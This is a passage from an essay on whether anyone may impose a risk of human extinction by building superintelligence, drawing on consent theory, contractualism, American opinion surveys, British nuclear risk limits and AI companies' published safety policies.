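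People who want to build superintelligence can also claim a veto over a ban on it. A dying woman who hopes that AI will cure her has not consented to a ban, and she may die because of it. The usual reply is that endangering people requires their consent, but declining to endanger them does not. In the taxi, the other passengers don't need the sick man's permission to stay on their side of the bridge. This reply is right but incomplete, because the passengers still owe him a good reason if he will die when they refuse.

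Similar disputes have arisen over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Critics say it must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) reply in *Earned Consent* that this requirement is not absolute. Most philosophers who want to preserve a role for consent without ruling out everyday risks such as road traffic have looked instead for conditions under which imposing a risk is fair.

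### Compensation and fair exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered whether a society should prohibit dangerous activities or allow them on condition that whoever causes harm compensates the victims. Compensation is not always enough, because people would still live in fear of assault if every attacker had to pay damages, and no payment can compensate the dead. But prohibition can be unfair too. If a state forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, although he might never have had an accident, the people made safer should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. Nozick did not think that a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on others was owed compensation.

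AI companies forced to stop would have a weak claim to compensation under Nozick's rule, because training a superintelligence is not an ordinary activity that people need for a normal life. If the companies went ahead and caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. They might instead pay everyone in advance. At the official American value of about $10 million for each death prevented, the payment for a ten per cent risk of death would be $1 million per person, nearly 12 times the country's yearly GDP per head. That is probably too low, because the official value is based on very small risks and people usually demand proportionally more to accept large ones. The companies could answer that cures and long lives are the payment, but people would receive those only if the gamble succeeded.

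Hansson's own solution begins with a right not to be exposed to risk. The right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition because each driver endangers the others and nearly everyone benefits from roads, including people who never drive but eat food delivered by lorry.

The risk from superintelligence is less mutual. A few companies would impose it on billions of people who impose nothing similar on them. The developers would die too if it went wrong, but if it went right they would gain profits and power that others would not. Governments could correct some of this by guaranteeing everyone a share of the benefits. They could do less about another difference. A system of mutual risks is fair over time because somebody who does badly out of one risky practice benefits from others,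 and a government can change the rules after a bad crash. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit from other practices or to change the rules.

### Consent inferred from other choices

Even if the public has not agreed, a developer might argue that public consent can be inferred. Wong examines this idea for deliberate changes to the climate in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. Häggström considers such changes perhaps the closest analogy to advanced AI because they too would affect virtually everyone. Wong distinguishes three kinds of consent.

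Explicit consent, the kind a patient gives before an operation, is practically impossible to obtain for a project that affects the whole planet, and future generations can't give it at all. Even people who can be asked may not understand a risk that scientists themselves do not understand, and their agreement is hardly voluntary if they can't opt out.

Under implied consent, a developer may infer that people would accept advanced AI because they have accepted another technology that is about as dangerous. Wong objects that this requires measuring how dangerous each technology is, which is difficult when the probabilities are unknown. People may also apply different values in different parts of life, and those values change. The method gives power to the experts who measure the risks, because they can infer the public's consent without asking. It is also hard to apply to superintelligence,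 because people have accepted few comparable risks. They fly, drive and live near chemical plants, but none of these carries anything like a ten per cent chance of killing everyone.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were rational and well informed. It is the easiest kind of consent for a developer to claim because nobody has to collect it. But people disagree about what a good life is, and a technology that changes the conditions of human life bears directly on that disagreement. Some would welcome a world in which machines do all the important work, and others would find it empty. It is hard to describe an ideal decision-maker who represents both groups without favouring one.

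Wong adds that the kind of consent people demand depends on their view of democracy. Those who want citizens to take part directly in decisions tend to require explicit consent, while those who favour representative government may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. He therefore warns against concluding that a project is undemocratic just because not everyone explicitly agreed to it.

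### A gamble in each person's interest

Contractualists offer a more precise version of hypothetical consent. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individuals' complaints one by one without adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges each person's complaint about a risk by their prospects beforehand, an approach known as ex ante contractualism. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks the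 government may use it because it gives every child better prospects. On his view, the government could not use it if doctors knew in advance which thousand children would die, because each of those children would have a far stronger complaint than a child left with a limp.

With superintelligence, as with the second vaccine, nobody knows beforehand who will lose. If Bostrom's figures are right, nearly everyone also gains in expectation. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live 60 more years would have a 90 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years, for an average of 1,260. In a choice between launching now and never launching, an ex ante contractualist therefore seems bound to permit a ten per cent risk of extinction that nobody agreed to. This is awkward for contractualism, which many philosophers adopt because it protects individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit.

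#### People who would lose

The result depends on how many years superintelligence adds to each life. At a ten per cent risk, a person gains only if success adds more than a ninth of the years they have left. To break even, an 80-year-old with nine years left needs one extra year, a 20-year-old needs nearly seven, and a ten-year-old with 70 years left needs almost eight. If success added five years to every life, launching would be a good bet for the old but not for the young, who could reasonably reject it.

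The young have a stronger complaint if waiting is possible. Suppose another year of research would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in that year, so waiting raises her chance of living to see a successful launch from 90 per cent to 90.9. For an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying that year, waiting lowers it from 90 per cent to 81.9. On Bostrom's figures, launching immediately would shorten her expected life by about 13 years, while waiting would shorten his by about 113.

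*On Ex Ante Contractualism*, by the philosopher Korbinian Rüger, defines ex ante contractualism as choosing the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim. The 85-year-old's claim is much stronger than the 20-year-old's, and because contractualists do not add up claims, it would prevail even against a billion 20-year-olds. Someone who will die tomorrow has a stronger claim still. He would lose a 90 per cent chance of a very long life by waiting, whereas waiting could raise a young person's chance by at most about ten percentage points, even if research removed the risk completely. Since somebody is always about to die, an ex ante contractualist who accepted these figures would have to favour launching at once at any risk below about 50 per cent, however quickly research was making AI safer.

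Contractualists can resist this conclusion by giving more weight to a claim not to be killed than to a claim to be saved. A failed launch would kill the young person, while a delay would let the dying man die of his illness. At a ten per cent risk, the claim not to be killed would have to count about nine times as much as the claim to be saved in order to outweigh it. People will disagree about whether that is reasonable, so the contractualist still has to weigh claims, much as the utilitarian did.

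People who do not want very long lives have a different complaint. Suppose a woman of 30 expects to reach 80 and sees no value in the extra centuries that superintelligence might give her. A ten per cent risk of extinction would take away five of her remaining 50 years on average. Life after superintelligence would have to be about 11 per cent better than life now to make up for that loss. Bostrom would reply that she is probably put off by the misery of old age as it is now. But if she has considered this and still doesn't want the extra time, it is difficult to tell her that the gamble is in her interest.

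Other people care less about their own lifespan than about whether humanity survives. A grandmother might accept a ten per cent risk to herself and refuse the same risk for the whole species. Contractualists usually count only complaints that people make on their own behalf, so her fear of extinction counts only as far as extinction would make her own life worse. On this view, people who would never come to exist have no complaint. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt that contractualism covers everything wrong with risking extinction.

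#### Judging by what happens

Some contractualists would judge a risk by how people actually fare (ex post) instead of by their prospects beforehand (ex ante). Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism leads to conclusions its supporters would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post approach. If superintelligence killed everyone, each victim would have lost decades of life, and having had good odds beforehand would do little to make up for that loss.

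The ex post approach has trouble justifying everyday risks. If a million people on the ground each face a one-in-a-million chance of death so that others can fly, somebody will probably die, and that person's life matters more than any passenger's convenience. The approach also doesn't clearly forbid building superintelligence. People who died during a delay would have lost at least as much as people who died in a failed launch, so both groups would have grave complaints.

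Compensation gives a further reason to doubt that good odds are enough to justify imposing a risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If the bet was fair to everyone when it was made, those who lose it seem to have no grounds for complaint. Yet most people think that a society that benefits from cars owes something to a pedestrian hit by one.

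*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, by Steuwer, proposes a compromise that reduces the weight of a complaint when the harm is objectively unlikely, but not when people merely don't know whether it will happen. This matters for AI because a P(doom) mostly reflects ignorance. A finished system's goals might already determine whether it would kill everyone. If so, there would be no objective ten per cent chance, and on Steuwer's view the developers could not give each person's complaint only a tenth of the weight of a complaint against certain death. This makes the gamble harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, because the claims of people whom a successful launch would save would also keep their full weight.

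### Hypothetical consent and actual refusal

A person may refuse a gamble even if it is in her interest. A surgeon may assume that an unconscious accident victim would agree to a blood transfusion. But if he finds a signed card in her wallet refusing blood on religious grounds, he may no longer assume this, even if he is sure that a rational patient would accept. Guessing what people would agree to can be reasonable when nobody can ask them, but it serves no purpose once they have answered.

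Wong cites a more fundamental objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a hypothetical agreement isn't even a weak form of agreement, because nobody has agreed to anything. If the gamble is justified, it is justified by the reasons that would lead rational people to accept it, so a developer might as well state those reasons and leave consent out. The reasons may still be good. A state may require vaccinations over some parents' objections because protecting other children justifies it, but it can't honestly claim that those parents consented.

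Häggström suspects that the average person would react with disbelief if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would reject even one per cent. A defender of Bostrom could reply that such people are confused about what they really want, and Bostrom himself allows that some may be. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he objects to giving people longer lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing them. A ten per cent risk is easier to defend, but it is still much more than paternalists normally impose. A mistaken seat belt law, for example, would make people a little less comfortable but would not kill them.

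People can understand a risk and still reasonably refuse it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver carefully and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could still reasonably say no. People rightly demand more certainty when more is at stake, and for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger.

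For example, a developer might estimate the risk of extinction at 2 per cent. A member of the public might think there is a 90 per cent chance that he is right, but that the risk is 50 per cent if he is wrong. Her estimate should then be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or about 7 per cent, with 5 percentage points coming from the possibility that he is wrong. She could accept all his reasoning about costs and benefits and still reasonably refuse the risk.

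### One shared gamble or a certain sacrifice

In footnote 21, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill, and critics have used this to attack the model. At his break-even risk, a launch has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Life expectancy would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that certain sacrifice monstrous, so the critics ask why the gamble should be any better.

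In expected deaths, a ten per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people is equivalent to sacrificing 800 million people with certainty to benefit the other 7.2 billion.

Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only what increases life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between actively killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue. The critics can remove that difference by changing their example slightly. Suppose instead that a new AI system will certainly release a poison that kills a random tenth of humanity. Launching that system would continue technological progress as much as taking the ten per cent gamble would.

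Fairness is a better way to distinguish the shared gamble from the certain sacrifice. In the gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas in the sacrifice some people get long lives because others die. Choosing the victims at random would give everyone an equal chance beforehand, and the critics suggest choosing whole groups of family and friends so that they aren't separated, but the outcomes would still be unequal. People who care about equal outcomes therefore have a reason to prefer the gamble, as Bostrom also pointed out.

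Frick's contractualism distinguishes them only sometimes. He requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time. If officials held a lottery and then killed the losers, they could not justify the killing to the losers, who would by then be identified and have nothing left to gain. But with the poison, the victims are selected and killed in one step, so there is no such stage. Everyone's prospects beforehand are good, as with the second vaccine, so ex ante contractualism seems to permit the launch. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to conclude that good prospects for each person are not enough to justify imposing a risk of death, including in the shared gamble.

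The possibility of extinction, by contrast, makes the gamble look worse than the sacrifice. Even sacrificing 97 per cent of people would leave 240 million, roughly as many as lived two thousand years ago, and they could rebuild, whereas a failed gamble would leave nobody. Anyone who gives weight to humanity's future therefore has a reason to consider the gamble worse. The critics conclude that if the sacrifice is horrible, the gamble must be at least as bad.

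This step needs more argument. The sacrifice may be horrible mainly because it is unfair, and the gamble is not unfair in that way, so the critics need to show that the danger of extinction is at least as bad as the unfairness it replaces. It surely is for people who care a lot about the future, but for someone who cares only about people alive today, the gamble may still be better than the sacrifice. The objection does succeed against anyone who argues that a launch is permissible because it raises average life expectancy, since the same reasoning would permit killing 800 million people.

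### The consent of a majority

Häggström accepts that nobody can ask for everyone's agreement, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls this a reasonable minimum before "the most momentous action ever" taken by humanity. In his 2025 paper, he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw no sign of either. He also thinks companies would need the public's agreement even without a danger of extinction, because successful AI would disrupt every kind of work and transform society.

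Requiring majority approval would avoid the veto problem and still stop a company from deciding alone. It is less clear what the majority would approve, since a vote could cover a single launch or the whole course of development, and could set a maximum risk or leave that to the developers. The result might also depend on whether voters could choose a delay. About two billion children under 15 would bear the risk for longest but could not vote.

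A majority might also neglect the people with the most urgent interest in the decision. Half of humanity is younger than about 31, and most voters could wait for a safer launch. They could easily outvote the old and the dying, who could not wait.

Even a majority vote in favour of building advanced AI would not mean that the minority had consented. If two-thirds of humanity agreed, nearly 2.7 billion people would still face a risk of death that they had not accepted.

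## What risks the public accepts

No government has held a public vote on superintelligence. The evidence about what risks people would accept comes instead from polls of thousands of Americans about advanced AI, psychological studies of why people take some risks and refuse others, and the limits regulators have set on the danger from nuclear power stations. This evidence suggests that most people would refuse a ten per cent risk of extinction, but it does not establish the highest risk they would accept.

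### Surveys on advanced AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, sponsored it. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The description included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

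Of these respondents, 64 per cent thought that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait for confirmation that it can be made safe and controllable, including 30 per cent who said never. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The survey also asked whether particular benefits and dangers were good reasons for or against building such systems. Two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, while 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Fifty-eight per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 22 per cent thought it was a bad one. Asked about less powerful "expert-level AI", 83 per cent said curing diseases was a good reason. The two questions concerned different systems, so comparing the answers gives only a rough guide. Still,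 the gap suggests that many people who want cures do not want to live for centuries, or do not want superintelligence to make that possible. Bostrom's case for hurrying depends heavily on people gaining those extra centuries of life.

A newer poll found even larger majorities for caution. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters recruited through online panels in June 2026. Of these, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 per cent disagreed. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated the 82 per cent figure, since people tend to agree with statements put to them.

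The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative. Offered either no regulation or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, voters preferred the ban by 63 per cent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66 per cent to 21. The question described standards that would stop AI from evading human control, so voters who chose them were not accepting the danger. Someone who doubts that any standard could do this may want a ban for the same reason that most voters wanted standards.

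Neither survey specified how safe AI would have to be. One respondent might call a one-in-a-million chance of extinction safe, and another might accept one in a thousand. Hardly anyone would call a one-in-ten chance safe, so the results count against a developer who believes the risk is that high, but much less against one who believes it is one in 100,000.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking whether people think creating AI is subject to a constraint. In this university survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, about 27 per cent agreed and about 50 per cent disagreed with the statement "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence". When asked whether the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, 36 per cent agreed and 34 per cent disagreed.

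The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, and did not mention superintelligence. A person could easily approve of such systems and still reject a risk to everyone's life. But the answers suggest that the opposition in the other two surveys is more than a general dislike of AI.

That opposition may not be very strong. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.2 that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 that its development should be sped up. Yet 56 per cent said they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. People may oppose something in a survey without thinking about it much, and they might change their minds if a politician they trusted took the other side.

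#### Who objects

In Bostrom's model, old people have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, and in Jones's, poor people should take larger gambles for economic growth. Most of these surveys found those groups less favourable to AI than other people. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. In Rethink Priorities' survey, people over 65 were particularly opposed to speeding up AI, and people on lower incomes worried more about it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, those who wanted work on superhuman AI to continue under present conditions were disproportionately young, and two-thirds were men.

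The pattern is not entirely consistent. Eom and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very risky for society, against 44 per cent of those over 65. But the oldest group was also the least likely to expect large benefits. Old people may doubt that a cure would reach them in time, or may care more about their grandchildren than about their own remaining years. A developer who wants to hurry for the sake of the old and the poor cannot claim that these groups have asked for faster development.

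All these respondents were American, but Häggström wants the consent of a majority of the world. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. More than a third of humanity lives in China and India, so an American majority against superintelligence is weak evidence of a global one.

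### The highest acceptable risk

None of these surveys asked people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for very large benefits. That figure would be the most useful one for this dispute, because it could be compared with the break-even risks in the economic models.

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts how likely and how damaging they thought 18 possible harms from AI were. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. Voters considered existential risks more likely than the experts did, and were more in favor of slowing AI down.

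This leaves two explanations for the voters' caution. If they want to slow down because they think a catastrophe is likely, good evidence that the risk is low might change their minds. Such evidence would have much less effect if they object to anyone taking such a risk on their behalf. To tell the two apart, a survey would have to state a probability and ask whether it was low enough to accept.

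Ratings of how risky something feels do not measure what probability of death people would tolerate, so they cannot replace asking people directly. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated what AI might do within ten years. AI that humans can no longer control scored 57 per cent for risk, below the 67 per cent for AI that supervises our private lives. Some respondents may have taken loss of control to mean a faulty machine rather than the end of humanity.

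Health economists have a suitable method called the standard gamble. They ask a patient to choose between living with an illness and taking a treatment that will either cure her or kill her, and vary the chance of death until she finds it hard to choose. A survey on AI could offer a choice between life as it is now and the launch of an AI that would either give everyone a long, healthy life or kill everyone. It could then add the option of a safer launch ten years later. It could also include a gamble that risked only the respondent's life, and the difference between her answers would show how much she cared about extinction beyond her own death.

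The survey results could weaken either side's case. If most people would accept a 15 per cent risk to everyone, opponents could no longer say that the public refuses the gamble. If most would accept no more than 0.1 per cent, even the very cautious planner in Growiec and Prettner's main example, who accepts 0.28 per cent, would take more risk than they would. Many people find small probabilities hard to think about, so the answers would be imprecise, but a survey would not need much precision to distinguish 10 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

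### Whether better-informed people would say the same

Defenders of AI development can object that most people know little about AI and that their answers change with the wording of the question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when.

Voters' support for a ban on local data centres depended heavily on the alternative they were offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between a ban and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Only 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative included safety rules. It is reasonable to support a ban only when the alternative is worse, so the difference does not mean the voters were confused. But a survey that offers poor options can make people look more hostile to a technology than they are.

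A majority supported government oversight of advanced AI in all eight versions of the question, with support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent depending on the wording. However, the institute wrote all eight versions, and an opponent of regulation might have found a wording that drew less support.

#### What people know about AI

Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the opposition. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. But some of the questions were about AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down. Anyone who had followed the warnings about AI would have found these easier, which may explain part of the difference.

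By contrast, support for unrestricted development was relatively high among respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge (46 per cent) and those working in AI or machine learning (52 per cent). They may understand the technology better than the quiz could measure, or they may favour it because they earn their living from it. Support was also relatively high among low scorers on the quiz, at 39 per cent. The views of "the informed public" therefore depend on who counts as informed.

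#### What people think after hearing the arguments

At the Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a public discussion. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

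According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, to 56.9 per cent. Most people didn't change their estimates, but 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

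This is weak evidence that informed people would reject the gamble. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A talk by an optimist might have moved newcomers in the other direction. The survey also asked people how large they thought the risk was, and an estimate of 70 per cent doesn't show how much risk a person would accept.

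A citizens' assembly would be a better test. The organisers would choose members by lot, invite witnesses from both sides and give the members several days to question them before voting on what risk they would accept and under what conditions. This would be a fair way to test a developer's belief that informed people would endorse the risk, though the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that they would.

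### Risks people choose and risks others impose

People's actions are some evidence of the risks they accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had, through trial and error, reached a reasonable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar activities. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, hunting, smoking and using electricity, and compared these rates with the monetary value of each activity's benefits.

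Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He thought that people judged other risks against the death rate from disease, about one death per million hours of life, and he found that some dangerous sports came close to that rate. A ten per cent risk of extinction over ten years is about 1.2 deaths per million hours. At that rate, superintelligence would impose on everyone a level of risk that, by Starr's account, people accept mainly in activities they choose.

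Starr also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, which could help the case for building AI. Under this rule, people would accept 1,000 times the risk for ten times the benefit, which would offset their accepting 1,000 times less risk when it is involuntary. But Starr derived the rule from a handful of ordinary activities, and his data don't show that it holds for a danger to the whole species.

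His method also assumes that people endorse the risks they put up with. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by surveying 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, or their spouses. Participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much riskier each could be, or how much safer it would have to be, to be acceptable.

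The participants thought many existing risks were too high, so they had been putting up with dangers they did not endorse. They would accept more risk for greater benefits, as Starr had found, and more from activities people choose. They also tolerated more risk when it was familiar, well understood and under the control of those exposed. They were particularly wary of nuclear power, which they saw as new, involuntary, dreadful and capable of killing many people at once.

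Superintelligence has all these features, so this research predicts people will demand a much lower risk from it than expected deaths alone would suggest. The study gives no reliable figure for how much lower, because it was small and its participants all came from one town and were unusually active in public life.

Nearly every account of consent treats whether people chose a risk, and whether they can control it, as relevant to whether the risk wrongs them. So a defender of AI gives a poor answer to people who care about choice and control by saying that their reactions are prejudices and that one death is as bad as another. That answer is fair when people fear novelty for its own sake, though estimates for new technologies do tend to be less reliable.

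### Limits for nuclear power stations

Britain has turned similar judgements into numbers. After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. It did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

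The regulator set the tolerability limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk of dying on the roads at the time. It would rule out an activity above that limit whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. The limit for workers was 1 in 1,000. The regulator regarded risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

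To compare these limits with a ten per cent risk of extinction over ten years, let r be a constant yearly risk. Then

(1 − r)<sup>10</sup> = 0.9, which gives r ≈ 1.05 per cent.

This is about 100 times the limit for the public and 10 times the limit for nuclear workers, who choose their jobs and receive wages for them. It would more than double the world's current death rate.

The comparison depends on the period over which the risk is spread. The table shows how the comparison changes with the period and the size of the risk.

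| Total risk of extinction | Period | Average risk per year | Multiple of the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 105 |
| 10% | 80 years | 0.13% | 13 |
| 2% | 10 years | 0.2% | 20 |
| 0.28% | 10 years | 0.028% | 3 |

A developer would have to spread a ten per cent risk over more than 1,000 years to keep it within the limit. The two per cent that Aaronson would tolerate exceeds the limit even when spread over a normal lifetime. Even the 0.28 per cent that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept is about three times the limit if spread over a decade.

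These limits apply to the risk each individual faces, so they treat a danger to one person the same as an equal danger to everyone at once. The Health and Safety Executive proposed a separate limit for large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if it were likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A one per cent yearly risk of extinction is 50 times that limit, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the smallest accident the limit covers.

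The British limits give a clear reason to reject a ten per cent risk of extinction, but they do not establish what level would be low enough. One way to extend the rule to extinction is to keep the expected number of deaths the same. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is one death per century, which would limit the risk of killing 8 billion people to about one in 800 billion a year. But the regulator never intended its rule for such a case, and nobody could show that any technology met that limit.

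#### Whether the limits apply to AI

Defenders of AI can argue that a risk limit designed for power stations is far too strict for AI. A country can get a power station's electricity from other sources, but superintelligence might cure most diseases, and no other technology may be able to do that for a long time. Medical practice partly supports this argument, because surgeons perform operations that kill several per cent of patients when the alternative is worse.

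But those patients agree to their operations, and most are already seriously ill. Doctors accept only much smaller risks when they treat healthy people. The old smallpox vaccine killed roughly one or two in every million first-time recipients, although it protected them from an often fatal disease. This suggests that a large benefit can justify a risk to healthy people, but not that it can justify a ten per cent risk.

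A better argument for treating AI differently is that everybody would share the danger from superintelligence. An upper limit on risk stops a government from gravely endangering the few people who live near a power station for the benefit of millions elsewhere. If the benefits of superintelligence were also widely shared, that kind of unfairness would largely disappear. Some would remain, because people differ in how much they have to gain. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, a one per cent risk from AI would multiply the chance of dying this year by about 15.

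Nuclear operators also have to show that they meet the limits. They estimate how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, work out which combinations of failures would release radiation, and let inspectors check the analysis. They cannot rely on experience alone, because it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a fatal accident to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. AI developers have no comparable model of how a superintelligence might fail.

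The British limits show what one democracy required of a dangerous industry after a public debate, which makes them a useful benchmark for AI development even though they don't legally apply to it. A developer who wants to exceed them a hundredfold needs a much stronger justification than power companies give.

### What AI companies say they will tolerate

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations following standard risk management decide how much risk is acceptable before they assess a particular danger. An organisation that sets its limit only after seeing the results can easily choose one that its product meets.

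Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They looked for a stated risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, such as a less than one per cent chance of more than $500 million of economic damage in a year. None of the policies contained one.

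Several companies describe the harm without giving a probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop. xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from misuse, but none for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind expressly declines to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misalignment because it considers that part of its policy exploratory. Readers of these policies therefore cannot tell whether a ten per cent chance of extinction would be too high.

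The companies also said almost nothing about consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the 12 scored zero on this measure. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for drawing on research and discussions within the industry, neither of which involves asking the public. All 12 scored zero for explaining why their tolerance differed from the norms in other industries.

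The audit covers only published policies, so a company may have a stricter limit that it keeps private. But a private limit cannot show public agreement, because people cannot judge a limit they haven't seen. The audit also assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The OpenAI and Anthropic policies that Stelling and colleagues examined also let each company consider its rivals' conduct. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed equally dangerous AI without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. That may be true of each company on its own, but under policies like these, one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards without anyone deciding how much danger the public should bear. The British limits, by contrast,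 do not rise when a neighbouring power station becomes more dangerous.

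## Who has the authority to decide

The British regulator could set limits for nuclear power stations because Parliament had created it and could abolish it. Its authority did not depend on choosing the right limits. Similarly, if a court wrongly acquits a burglar after a fair trial, the police must still let him go. A mob that drags him out of his house is right about his guilt but has no authority to punish him.

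An AI company could prove that building superintelligence is a good bet for humanity and still lack the right to make that bet. The philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that being right does not make someone the boss. Expertise gives people some claim to be followed, as when passengers obey a pilot in an emergency, but those passengers already agree that they want to land safely. People disagree about how much danger to accept in exchange for cures or wealth, and knowing how to train an AI model gives nobody special insight into that question.

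### What makes a decision legitimate

A collective decision is normally legitimate when the people it affects have authorised the decision-maker and can examine the reasons, hold the decision-maker to account, and reverse the decision later.

Authorisation requires less than individual consent, because someone who loses a vote has still had a say. Political theorists disagree about who should have a vote on what, but many think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle is hard to apply to ordinary policies, since a tax in one country slightly affects people in dozens of others. That problem doesn't arise with a risk of extinction, which affects everybody about as much as anything could, so the principle implies that all of humanity should have a say in decisions about superintelligence.

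People with different values must be able to assess the reasons for a decision. Almost anyone can weigh a promise to cure cancer, but a promise that enhanced beings will fill the galaxy appeals only to people who already share a particular idea of a good future. People also need the evidence behind the reasons, so a company that keeps its most important safety data secret is asking the public to trust its conclusion.

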